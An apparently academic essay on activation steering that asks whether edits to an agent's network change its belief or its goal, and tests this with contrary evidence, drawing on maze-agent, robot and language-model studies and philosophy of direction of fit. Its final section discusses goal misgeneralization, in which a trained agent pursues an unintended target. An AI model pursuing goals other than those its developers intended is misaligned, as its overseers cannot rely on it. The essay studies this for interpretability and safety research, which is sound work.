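# Testing whether steering changed an agent's belief or its goal by showing it contrary evidence

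## Steered agents and the two tests

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by altering its internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers use it on language models, robots and simulated agents that navigate. The result can be hard to interpret when the agent is looking for something. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed a single number inside a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. The agent often ignored the cheese and walked to an empty part of the maze.

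That walk fits several explanations. The edit may have changed where the agent believed the cheese was. It may have replaced the agent's goal of reaching the cheese with the goal of reaching another place. Or it may have made one part of the maze attractive without changing the belief or the goal. Two tests can help distinguish these explanations by showing the agent evidence against its phantom target (the location an edit points to when the real target is not there). One test puts the real target in view along the way, and the other lets the agent reach the phantom target and find nothing there.

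### What steering does to a network

A policy network takes an agent's observation *o* and outputs a probability π(*a* | *o*) for each available action *a*. In the maze case, the observation is a 64×64-pixel colour image of the maze, and the five actions are a step in each of four directions and doing nothing. The agent takes one action, the network receives a new image, and the process repeats. Trial-and-error training set the network's roughly 3.5 million parameters, which do not change afterwards.

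The agent turns a picture into an action through many layers, each of which computes a set of numbers, called activations, from the numbers before it. Unlike the parameters, activations change with every picture. Steering alters some activations partway through the computation, and the remaining layers run on the altered values.

There are two common ways to steer a network, and *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) uses both on networks that guide a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The first is to set an activation to a fixed value β, replacing whatever the network had computed. The maze edit did this by setting one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5. The second is to add a vector, so that the activations *h* become *h* + α*d*, where *d* is a direction and α is the strength. Researchers usually get *d* by recording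 activations in two contrasting situations and subtracting one set from the other. The maze team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, has a toy example with only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese in the picture and (0, 2) without it, the "cheese vector" is (1, 1). Subtracting that vector from a later state of (2, 5) gives (1, 4), and the network continues from there.

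Setting an activation to a fixed value erases what the network computed there, while adding to the activation only shifts it, so a change in what the agent observes can still affect the result. This difference matters when testing whether an agent responded to new evidence.

Steering of this sort already works outside simulation. Makowski and colleagues first let a robot's network run unsteered, and only after the robot had gone wrong did they add a vector that prompted explicit reasoning. The robot succeeded in 74.4% of trials with this intervention, compared with 37.2% without steering.

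Sending an agent to a chosen place is easier if you can find a target-tracking feature, a part of the network's activity that varies with the location of the thing the agent was trained to reach. Mini and colleagues found eleven in the maze network. Each is a 16×16 grid of activations, laid out like a coarse map of the picture, with high values around the cheese that move when the cheese moves.

Tracking the target is only a correlation, and it doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the information. A record of where the cheese is could work as a belief, as part of an instruction to go there, or as a bright patch that attracts the agent. Mini and colleagues call the eleven grids goal representations, but they report in an appendix that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. A reader of the blog post asked why the team spoke of motivation when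 the edited grid might encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Someone replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is *counts* as retargeting its cheese-seeking motivation. If the term is used that way, the two descriptions hardly conflict, but they are still worth distinguishing because they lead to different expectations about what the agent will do when it sees contrary evidence.

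### Four explanations of one walk

A **belief edit** changes where the agent believes the target is, but not what it seeks. Suppose someone hears that her keys are on the kitchen table when they are actually in her coat. Going to the kitchen is a mistake, but it is sensible given what she heard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise allows that an agent in a grid world can miss its goal and still be acting sensibly given its inaccurate map.

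A **goal edit** changes what the agent is trying to reach or bring about. For example, a man sets out to buy bread, decides on the way that he would rather have flowers, and turns towards the florist, though he still knows where the bread is.

A **salience edit** draws the agent to a location without changing its beliefs or goals. Similarly, a driver who stares at a broken-down car on the hard shoulder can drift toward it, even though she doesn't expect to find anything there or want to go there.

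The fourth possibility is that the edit only triggers a sequence of movements, with no target involved, much as people type an old password out of habit. An agent whose edit happened to favour "up, up, right" would reach the same square as one that was heading for it.

The closest current parallel to this list comes from robotics. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments on a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Two objects sat at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. The researchers edited the model at one of three sites without changing the images or the instruction. An early edit, at the noun in the instruction, changed what the robot was looking for. A middle-layer edit, at the image positions, changed where it perceived each object.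 A late edit, at the position from which the model reads out its action, changed the represented position of the target. At each site, swapping in activations from a run aimed at the other object redirected the planned reach to that object. Editing only a handful of features reproduced between 84% and nearly 100% of the shift on scenes that the researchers had not used to choose the features.

The edit to the noun looks like a goal edit, and the edit to the image positions looks like a belief edit. The late edit is harder to classify, because a "target position" that close to the output could be the model's estimate of the object's location or already nearly a motor command. Nobody could have told which kind each edit was by watching the arm. The other object was at the far end of the table, so the arm never reached for an empty spot, and the experiment doesn't include the evidence needed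 to test these labels.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) make the general point that "behavioral equivalence does not imply mechanistic equivalence". To demonstrate this, they trained language models to work through a list of moves and write down the running state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then altered the activity that encoded the bit but left the written text unchanged. The models applied the next move to the altered bit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for edits of the same complexity in random directions. When the researchers swapped the next move for a different one, the answer changed to match. An edit that merely pushed the model towards a particular answer would not have this effect.

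Shih and colleagues also tried a standard steering vector, made by averaging activity over many examples. In the first version, it produced the desired next state 64% of the time, not far behind the other edit. But at most 13% of the vector's energy lay in the part of the activity that encoded the bit, so the two edits had plainly done different things at the point where they were applied, despite their similar success. They don't rule out that later layers convert one kind of change into the other. The difference between the edits showed up afterward, when something else in the situation changed. The tests with contrary evidence use the same idea.

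Whether steering changed a belief or a goal matters because the remedies differ. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may choose badly because it misunderstands the situation, prefers the wrong outcome or fails to act on what it believes or prefers. These failures can look alike but need different interventions. Correcting a false belief restores the old behaviour, but an agent whose goal has changed will keep pursuing the new goal, and may do so more effectively because it is better informed.

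### The two tests

The **visible-target test** checks whether an agent heading for a phantom target changes course when the real one comes into view. The **empty-arrival test** checks whether the agent stays, searches nearby or leaves after reaching the phantom target and finding nothing. Both draw on an old philosophical criterion that a belief ought to change when evidence contradicts it, but a desire need not. At first sight, the four explanations predict the following:

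| Explanation | The real target comes into view | The agent arrives and finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief edit | Turns towards the real target | Searches nearby, or leaves to look elsewhere |
| Goal edit | Keeps going to the phantom | Stays, if being there was the new goal |
| Salience edit | Goes to whichever pulls harder | Hovers while the pull lasts, without searching |
| Triggered movements | Carries on with the sequence | Stops or walks on, wherever the sequence ends |

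The first test is good at separating a belief edit from a goal edit but poor at identifying a salience edit. If the artificial pull is weak, the agent turns aside for the real target and seems to have corrected a belief. If the pull is strong, the agent keeps walking and seems to have a new goal. The second test helps because a search around an empty square is hard to explain by attraction alone. The result is less informative if the agent stays on the square, since it may have got what it was after, it may be stuck, or the sequence may have run out.

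Triggered movements are the easiest to rule out, and doing so requires neither test. The experimenter can start the agent from the other side of the phantom target. If the agent is heading for a place, it will take different turns and end up at the same square, but if it is repeating a fixed sequence of moves, it will end up somewhere else.

The table also assumes that the new goal is the location itself. If the edit had instead made the agent seek some object other than cheese, the agent might search an empty square just as eagerly as one that still wanted cheese and wrongly believed it was there.

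### What the agent sees, what it keeps and how long the edit lasts

These predictions depend on the evidence being able to reach the agent and change something in it, but often it can't, or can't do so in the way the tests require.

Under *full observation*, the agent receives the whole situation at every step. The maze agent gets a picture of the entire maze, including the cheese, and the language models that Okcu and colleagues study get a complete text map of a small grid each time they move. Under *partial observation*, the agent sees only some of the situation, as a robot does with a forward-facing camera. The visible-target test is most natural under partial observation, because the target can start out of sight and come into view when the agent turns a corner. A fully observing agent has had the real target in view since its first step. If it walks to the phantom anyway, it has in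 a sense been failing the visible-target test all along, but we can't watch how it responds to discovering the target.

Agents also differ in whether their networks have memory. A network *without memory* computes each action from the current observation alone. This is true of the maze network and, in effect, of the agents of Okcu and colleagues, which get no record of earlier steps. Such a network has no earlier belief to revise. It also can't store a sequence of movements, so a "triggered sequence" would have to be a string of separate reactions to successive pictures. A network *with memory* keeps information from earlier steps, which may be a set of internal numbers that it updates at each step or a store of past observations that it receives again as input. The robot navigation models of Makowski and colleagues have the second kind, a sample of earlier camera images, and they depend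 on it. One of them completed 58% of its routes with the images intact and 16% when the researchers blurred the earliest 90% of them.

The last difference is whether the edit is repeated. Researchers reapply a **sustained edit** at every step, so the network cannot remove it. They make a **released edit** once, to a network with memory, and later observations can overwrite it. In a memoryless network, a single edit disappears with the next observation, so anyone steering the maze agent along a whole path has to keep editing.

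This can wreck the comparison between belief and goal. Suppose the edit really does change where the agent takes the cheese to be, and suppose the agent then sees the cheese. At the next step the edit puts the phantom back. The agent walks on, exactly as if its goal had changed, because nothing it sees can get rid of the false belief. A steered agent that ignores the evidence under a sustained edit is therefore weak evidence for a goal edit. (An agent that turns aside *in spite of* a sustained edit tells us more, since the real target must have influenced it by some other route.)

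In 60 further trials with the robot arm, the researchers kept a fixed edit to the noun in place for the whole episode. The robot went for the other object every time and finished the task in 93% of trials, although the object it had been told to fetch was there throughout. The researchers did not hold edits to perceived location for a whole episode. A fixed edit to image positions becomes wrong as soon as things in the image move, so it would have to move with them. This makes belief edits of this kind harder to sustain than goal edits, at least in a robot that watches its own arm move.

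Language models have a kind of memory because each new word depends on the text so far and on stored activity from earlier words. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual practice as steering at successive positions so that the edit influences the whole response. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested shorter edits on four models and five tasks. A short edit starting at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the response, sometimes even when it covered only that token. In one kind of task, the edit affected the format of an answer that came after a stretch of reasoning, well after the steering had ended.

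In contrast, *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that replacing the activation at one token had little effect on the model's internal state at the next step, and it recommends repeating the edit for as long as the effect should last. The two results may be compatible. The sparse autoencoder study included a condition with the text held fixed, so the edit could not change the words that followed. Zhu and Zhu let the model write freely, so early steering could change the first few words, which the model then read as context for the rest. If those words carry the effect, it can continue after the steering stops without any lasting belief-like state. Later contrary evidence would then have to compete with the model's own earlier sentences, which remain in its context.

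## What contrary evidence should do to a belief and to a goal

Philosophers call the criterion behind the two tests *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken. If the world doesn't match a desire, the desire is unsatisfied, but that alone is no reason to drop it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it.

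### The shopping list and Smith's criterion

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man bought margarine, the man has made a mistake in his shopping and the detective has made a mistake in his record. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that the detective fixes the mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper fixes it by changing what is in the basket.

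Anscombe's example is about where the mistake lies, whereas Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives an account of what beliefs and desires do. On Smith's criterion, a belief that *p*, where *p* is any statement, tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to endure and disposes its holder to make *p* true. For example, someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk stops believing there is milk in it, but if they want there to be milk, they still want it and go to the shop.

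Smith offered this as a rough simplification. It is attractive for steering experiments because it refers only to what the agent perceives, whether the state survives, and what the agent then does. An experimenter can control or observe at least the first and last of these.

### Beliefs that resist evidence and desires that yield to it

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives counterexamples to Smith's criterion for both belief and desire. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he stays sure even when he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance will change his mind. Both states seem to be beliefs, yet neither tends to disappear as the criterion requires. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning. When they start to lose, her desire that they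 do well disappears.

Smith suggested that a desire might also affect how someone bets, since a person who wants *p* should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with *p* as the prize. Sobel and Copp answer that Sue wants her team to beat its opponents in a real contest, which no lottery could award.

*The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (Law, 2007) adds cases from psychology. A person standing somewhere high can still believe she will fall even though she sees how solid the structure is, and psychiatrists have documented delusions that resist correction. Desires can also adapt to what is available. The economist Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women knew care was less available to them and had become content with less.

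One reply is that Smith wrote only "tends to", and a belief might tend to give way even when something stops it from doing so, just as sugar is soluble even if it fails to dissolve in saturated water. Law doesn't think this rescues the criterion. Suppose a teacher draws two lines, measures them as equal and then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer. The teacher still believes the lines are equal, and we have no reason to think this belief has any tendency to disappear.

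A weaker requirement handles most of these cases. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, proposes that a belief must be *capable* of rational revision in response to any available and sufficiently strong evidence against it, given how its holder's mind works. Strong emotion or inattention can keep a person from revising a belief that she is able to revise, just as padding can keep a glass from breaking without making it unbreakable. Jim's belief about arithmetic meets the requirement trivially if no evidence ever contradicts it. The Müller-Lyer case also seems compatible with the requirement, because the appearance of the lines is not strong evidence for someone who has just measured them. A delusion that nothing could shift would not count as a belief.

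Helton bases the requirement on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Beliefs ought to change in response to strong contrary evidence, so they must be able to. She extends this to artificial minds and allows that the conditions that block revision in them may be quite different from those in humans.

If this is right, a test with contrary evidence is more informative when the agent turns round, because that shows that evidence can change the state guiding it. If the agent walks on, we learn only that the state did not change on this occasion, and a sustained edit is one possible reason.

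A different problem is that some desires respond to evidence. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, describes someone who wants a coffee, remembers that it would be her third before noon, infers that it would make her nauseated and stops wanting it. The philosopher Alex Gregory takes such cases to support the view that a desire to do something *is* a belief that one has a reason to do it, provided the belief is suitably connected to motivation. If he is right, a goal edit is a kind of belief edit. McCormack thinks this view overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence, and instead compares desires to perceptual appearances, in which something looks good.

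I don't think the tests depend on who wins this dispute.

The evidence that ends the wish for coffee shows that the coffee isn't worth having. Seeing the cheese shows the agent where the cheese is, which counts against its goal of being somewhere else only if it wanted to be there for the cheese.

Some goals depend on beliefs. An agent that wants cheese and believes the cheese is at *x* will also want to get to *x*, and this derived goal should disappear if contrary evidence removes the belief. The tests therefore distinguish a belief edit from a goal that doesn't depend on where the agent believes the cheese is.

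### Whether the evidence registered

Smith wrote about a perception "with the content that not *p*" because saying that someone perceives *that* the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet, and a definition of belief can't rely on the notion of belief. The perception therefore has to be something less than a belief, but then it may have no effect on what she believes. For example, an experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to conclude that the road is wet.

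Sobel and Copp regard this as a dilemma for Smith and try two ways out. The first counts only perceptions that the agent takes as evidence against *p*, but taking something as evidence is already a belief. The second allows any mental state with the content that *p* is false, but then some desires fail the test too, because a settled contentment with never having seen Paris tends to end the desire to see it. They conclude that beliefs and desires probably differ in many of their roles, including their roles in inference, and that direction of fit may be only a metaphor.

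An experimenter has an easier task because she is diagnosing a state and doesn't have to define belief from scratch. But she needs grounds for thinking that the agent registered the evidence. An unsteered agent can provide some. If it heads for the cheese when the cheese comes into view from the same spot, the view contains enough information to redirect it. The tests can't be used on agents that ignore what they see even without steering. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the edit damaged the steered agent's ability to take in the view.

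### States that seem to be both

Smith held that no single state could have both directions of fit, since a state can't both persist and disappear when its holder perceives that *p* is false. *A State of Besire* (2021) counters that hope is a "besire", a state that is both belief-like and desire-like. Suppose Brown's boss tells him that he won't get a raise. Brown's belief that he will get one tends to vanish at once, but he can keep hoping until he sees his next pay cheque. Hope thus survives strong evidence, as a desire does, but ends when the evidence is conclusive, as a belief does.

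*A State of Besire* gives an example against the view that hope is only a belief combined with a desire. Vera and Alex each have a lottery ticket. Both want to win and think winning is possible but unlikely, so they have the same desire and the same belief. But only Alex hopes to win. He looks forward to the draw and plans what he would buy, while Vera refuses to get her hopes up.

Even if hope is a distinct state, persisting through some contrary evidence and giving up after more is only weak evidence of it. Any sufficiently confident belief will show the same pattern, as the five-box example below shows. An agent that ignores a glimpse of the cheese and gives up only after arriving may just have started out very confident.

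A more serious possibility for small networks is that a single signal both describes the world and directs action. Ruth Millikan's example is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. She doubts that a bee watching the dance forms a belief about nectar, combines it with a desire and works out where to go. If a target-tracking feature works like the dance, the question of whether editing it changed a belief or a goal may have no answer at the level of that feature, but there is still an answer to whether later observations can correct the signal.

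### Normative readings

Several philosophers respond to the counterexamples by defining direction of fit by how states *ought* to behave. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that beliefs are states we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes the full definition of desire, which says that a desire that *P* gives its holder a "subjective reason" to make *P* true if *P* is false. Fred's stubbornness is no longer a problem for this approach, because his belief ought to change even if it doesn't.

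Sobel and Copp object that the normative account gets the explanation backwards. They argue that beliefs and desires must answer to different norms because of some prior difference between them, just as murders are wrong because of some non-moral difference between murders and other killings. Gregory defends the normative account against two of their objections. Law accepts that different norms apply but denies that this distinguishes the two states, because one state can be subject to both kinds of norm at once. If someone offers you a fortune for believing that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it, you have evidence-based reasons to drop the belief and financial reasons to keep it.

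An experimenter can use a norm to work out how much evidence should be enough to change a belief of a given strength, then compare the agent's behaviour with that. She can't use the norm to establish whether she has produced a belief or a goal, because she observes only what the agent does. Before calculating how much evidence should be enough, she needs to specify which claim the evidence counts against.

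### The hypotheses differ in content too

Smith's criterion compares a belief and a desire with the same content. The belief edit and the goal edit usually differ in content as well. "The cheese is at *x*" is a belief about the cheese, while "be at *x*" is a goal about the agent. Separating the content from the attitude gives four possibilities:

| Content | As a belief | As a goal |
|---|---|---|
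| The cheese is at *x* | Goes to *x* for the cheese and gives up on *x* after learning that it is empty | Fetches the cheese and carries it to *x* |
| The agent is at *x* | Plans its route as though starting from *x* | Goes to *x* and stays there, whatever it finds |

The goal with the same content as the edited belief would make the agent carry the cheese to *x*. If the agent can't carry anything, that goal might never show in its behaviour.

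The difference in content also changes what counts as contrary evidence. An empty square at *x* contradicts the belief that the cheese is there, but it doesn't conflict with the goal of being at *x*. An agent with that goal that stays on the empty square is not an example of Smith's enduring desire, because its goal has already been achieved. Similarly, a goal-edited agent that sees the real cheese and walks past it may have updated its beliefs correctly, but the cheese's location doesn't matter to its goal.

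### Five boxes

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in any of five boxes. The agent wants the cheese and always searches the box it considers most likely to contain it. A released belief edit raises the agent's probability for box 4 to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.025 each. When the agent searches the box with the cheese, it misses the cheese 5% of the time, but it never sees cheese in an empty box.

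Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, gives the rule for updating after a failed search. Multiply the probability of the searched box by the miss rate *m*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After *k* empty looks in box 4, its probability is

0.9*m*ᵏ / (0.9*m*ᵏ + 0.1).

With *m* = 0.05, the agent's beliefs change as follows:

| Empty looks in box 4 | Probability of box 4 | Probability of each other box |
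|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

After one empty look, box 4 is still the most likely, so the agent looks there again. It leaves after the second empty look. An unedited agent that started with box 4 would leave after one look, because the probability would then be 0.01 for box 4 and 0.25 for each of the others. Searching the most likely box is also the fastest strategy here. Lidbetter shows that the best box to search next is the one with the highest chance of success per unit of search time, and in this example the boxes differ only in probability.

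A return to box 4, the phantom target, is compatible with an ordinary false belief. If the agent also looks once in each of the other four boxes and finds nothing, all five probabilities have been reduced by the same factor. Once they are rescaled to sum to 1, box 4 is again the most likely, at 0.31 against 0.17 for each of the others.

How long the agent keeps looking in box 4 depends on the miss rate, *m*. The edit gives box 4 a probability 36 times that of any other box (0.9 / 0.025), and each empty look multiplies that ratio by *m*. The agent leaves once the ratio after *k* empty looks, 36*m*ᵏ, falls below 1. At a miss rate of 50%, that takes six looks.

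The relevant miss rate is the one the agent assumes, which may be wrong. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, ships listened for the flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014) later computed a probability map for the French investigators, assuming that a ship passing within 1,730 metres would have detected a beacon with probability 0.77. The silence therefore counted heavily against the places the ships had covered. The wreck was in one of those places, and the beacons had probably failed in the crash. Stone and colleagues had doubted that the beacons worked, so they also produced a second map on the assumption that the beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. An agent that assumes the wrong miss rate can likewise abandon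 a box too early or keep searching it for too long without any change in its goal.

### How a sustained belief edit imitates a goal edit

Now suppose that the experimenter imposes the same edit again before each look. The agent looks in box 4, finds nothing and lowers its probability that the cheese is there to 0.31. That is still higher than its probability for any other box, so it stays. The edit then restores the probability to 0.9, and a second empty look lowers it to 0.31 again. Without the repeated edit, it would have fallen to 0.02. Every later look has the same effect, so the agent stays at box 4 indefinitely, even though its only goal is to get cheese.

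With a miss rate of 1%, looking in box 4 once and seeing nothing lowers the agent's probability for that box to 0.08 and raises each of the others to 0.23, so the agent sets off for another box. Before it can look there, the edit resets box 4 to 0.9 and the agent turns round. An observer would see the agent going back and forth near an empty box and could easily mistake this for attraction to the box.

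To find the threshold between these two patterns, compare box 4 with any other box after one empty look. Before rescaling, box 4 has 0.9*m* and the other box has 0.025. The agent stays if

0.9*m* > 0.025, or *m* > 1/36 ≈ 2.8%.

The threshold exists only because the agent chooses a box after looking and before the next edit. If the edit arrives between the look and the choice, the agent stays whatever the miss rate. What the agent has seen affects its choice only through its current belief about the cheese, so if the edit sets that belief to the same values before every choice, the agent chooses box 4 every time. An agent whose goal is to be at box 4 also chooses box 4 every time, whatever it has seen. The two agents behave identically in every possible run, so neither the visible-target test nor the empty-arrival test can tell them apart.

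This proof assumes that the edit controls everything in the network that carries information about the cheese's location, and that it sets the belief to a fixed value. The result changes if each edit instead multiplies the current odds in favour of box 4 by 36, in an agent that remembers its earlier looks. At a miss rate of 5%, each cycle of edit and empty look multiplies the odds by 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, so the agent becomes *more* confident in box 4 the longer it finds nothing there. At 1%, each cycle multiplies them by 0.36. The agent looks in box 4 four times, then searches elsewhere on the fifth look because the accumulated evidence outweighs the edit. The threshold is again a miss rate of 1/36, but below it the agent eventually searches elsewhere.

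### Seeing the cheese on the way

In the visible-target test of the released edit, the agent might be walking towards box 4 when it sees what looks like cheese at box 2. The sighting is 100 times as likely if the cheese is at box 2 as if it is at box 4. Before the sighting, the odds were 36 to 1 against box 2. Afterwards they are 100 to 36, or about 2.8 to 1, in favour, and the agent turns towards box 2.

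A fainter sighting that favoured box 2 by only 20 to 1 would leave the odds at 1.8 to 1 against box 2. The agent would keep walking to box 4, and an experimenter could mistake the belief edit for a goal edit. A second, independent sighting of the same strength would bring the odds to about 11 to 1 in favour of box 2, so it helps to keep the cheese in view for a while. (Researchers have measured a similar trade-off between steering strength and evidence in language models.) If a sustained edit resets the belief before each new view, the faint sightings can't add up, but a sighting of 100 to 1 would still redirect the agent to box 2 each time.

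An agent whose goal is to be at box 4 keeps going there however strong the evidence that the cheese is elsewhere. If the edit left its beliefs alone, it started with a probability of 0.2 for each box. Assuming the sighting favours box 2 over every other box by 100 to 1, this agent then gives box 2 a probability of 0.96, while the belief-edited agent gives it only 0.72. So the agent that walks past the cheese is more certain of the cheese's location than the agent that turns towards it.

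An agent that is merely attracted to box 4 is harder to predict. One simple model is that it scores each box by the probability that the cheese is there and adds a constant pull *s* to the score of box 4. With equal probabilities to begin with, any positive pull sends it to box 4. Whether it turns aside or stays then depends on the size of *s*:

- If *s* is below about 0.23, the agent turns aside for the cheese, and it leaves box 4 after one empty look. It resembles an agent with a false belief in both tests.
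- If *s* is between about 0.23 and 0.95, the agent turns aside for the cheese, but it stays at box 4 if it arrives and finds nothing.
- If *s* is above about 0.95, the agent ignores the cheese and stays at the empty box, as it would if its goal were to be there.

The middle range is the most useful for diagnosis, because an agent with a released belief edit should leave the empty box, while an agent whose goal is to be at box 4 should ignore the cheese. Running both tests on the same edit can therefore reveal a moderate pull that either test alone would misclassify.

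The same scoring rule describes an agent that still wants the cheese but has acquired a second, weaker goal of being at box 4. Distinguishing that goal from mere attraction to the box requires a different kind of evidence. McCormack retells the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want the radios on, sees nothing worthwhile in it and gets no satisfaction from it. His disposition persists when he sees that a radio is off, and it moves him to turn the radio on, so it seems to pass Smith's test for a desire. But nothing in the story suggests that he would go looking for radios or climb over a fence to reach one. If a wall blocks the way, an agent with even a weak goal of being at box 4 should take a detour, even one that takes the box out of sight. An agent that is only drawn to what it sees may press against the wall or lose interest.

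## The maze agent sent to a square without cheese

The maze agent sometimes went to the wrong place even before anyone steered it. It comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on mazes with cheese in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent, drawn as a mouse, ignored it and walked to the corner. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

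The agent's walk to the corner could reflect a wrong goal or a mistaken belief, although the term "goal misgeneralization" suggests that the goal is at fault. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that "might not recognize the coin" it was trained to collect once the coin is somewhere new, which sounds more like a failure of perception. They define goal misgeneralization by what the agent appears to pursue, and accept that other objectives could explain the same behaviour.

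### What the agent learned

The maze agent starts in the bottom left of a maze with only one direct route between any two squares. During training, it received a reward when it reached the cheese, and the episode ended. There are fifteen versions of the agent. For version *n*, the cheese in training was on a random free square within the top-right *n* × *n* corner. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the version with *n* = 5.

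Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They examined 5,239 runs in which the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner. They call the square where the paths separate the *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, and in the others it often went to the corner.

An agent that wanted cheese and planned well would care only about how many steps away the cheese was. This agent was also less likely to go for cheese that was far away in a straight line, even after the team controlled for the number of steps. Cheese far from the top-right corner had much less influence on the agent. In one maze it made a detour of four squares to get the cheese, but in another, where the cheese was farther from the corner, it didn't make a detour of two.

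The straight-line effect is small. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy of the team's predictions from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the effect disappears in some other versions of the agent. If the effect is real, actual cheese attracts this agent partly by being visually close, which makes it harder to tell a belief edit from a salience edit.

### Changing one activation

Mini and colleagues edited a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 grids of activations, called channels, and the team identified eleven by eye that track the cheese. In one of these, channel 55, the values around the cheese are normally about 0.6. To steer the agent toward a chosen square, they set the channel's activation for that square to +5.5, a strength they had chosen by hand on a single maze.

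This adds a false peak but leaves the normal values around the real cheese in channel 55 and the other ten channels. The later layers therefore receive a pattern that never occurred in training, with cheese apparently in two places and the false cheese about nine times as strong in one channel.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues used the *normalized path probability*. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gives to each action along the direct route to a square:

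*P* = [π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁)]^(1/*t*)

Here *s*₀ is the starting square, *t* is the number of steps to the target, and *aᵢ* is the action that takes the agent from *sᵢ* to the next square on the route. If a route has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is 0.405 and the score is the cube root of that, or 0.74. Taking the root keeps long routes from getting low scores merely for being long.

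In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all the squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, with a weaker edit in each. On a ten-step route, this increase doubles the agent's chance of making no wrong actions, from 1.3% to 2.6%. (The agent can recover from a wrong action, so its chance of eventually arriving is higher.) Moving real cheese to the target square gave higher scores than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the team didn't find.

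In a second experiment, Mini and colleagues used activations that the network had produced itself. They ran the network on another maze, copied the activations of the eleven channels, and put them into the run on the original maze, a method called *resampling*. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

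The comparison supports the view that these channels affect behaviour mainly by carrying the location of the cheese, though the 11% shows that they also carry something else. The 40% is consistent with this view because a new cheese location doesn't always require a different action. Both locations can lie down the same path, and the agent sometimes ignores cheese.

### Cheese in plain view

In some of the mazes that Mini and colleagues illustrate, the edit doesn't change the agent's most likely path. In the successful runs, the agent goes to the phantom target and ignores the real cheese. This looks like the result expected from a goal edit in the visible-target test, but the experiment wasn't designed as that test and lacks much of what it requires.

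The agent sees the whole maze from the first step, so the cheese never comes into view as new evidence. The agent also has no memory, so it carries no earlier belief that seeing the cheese could correct. The researchers keep applying the edit as the agent moves, and a false belief maintained this way can look exactly like a new goal.

The match is exact only if the edit controls all the network's information about the cheese's location. Here the real cheese could still influence the agent through ten unedited channels and some unidentified routes. That influence could have drawn the agent back, and in the successful runs it didn't. But the false signal was very strong, and a strong enough signal would override the real cheese's influence whether it worked as a belief or as a lure.

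The edited channels may also be how the network detects cheese. If you made someone who was looking for cheese see a second, much brighter piece at the other end of the room, and she walked towards it, you wouldn't conclude that she had stopped wanting cheese.

Even without any edit, this agent ignored visible cheese in 28.6% of the mazes with a decision square. A run in which the edited agent passes the cheese is therefore informative only if the unedited agent would have gone for the cheese in the same maze.

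The path scores can't replace the missing test, because Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes before measuring the scores, to reduce variance. The scores of 0.647 and 0.695 measure how well the edit directs the agent when there is no real cheese to draw it elsewhere.

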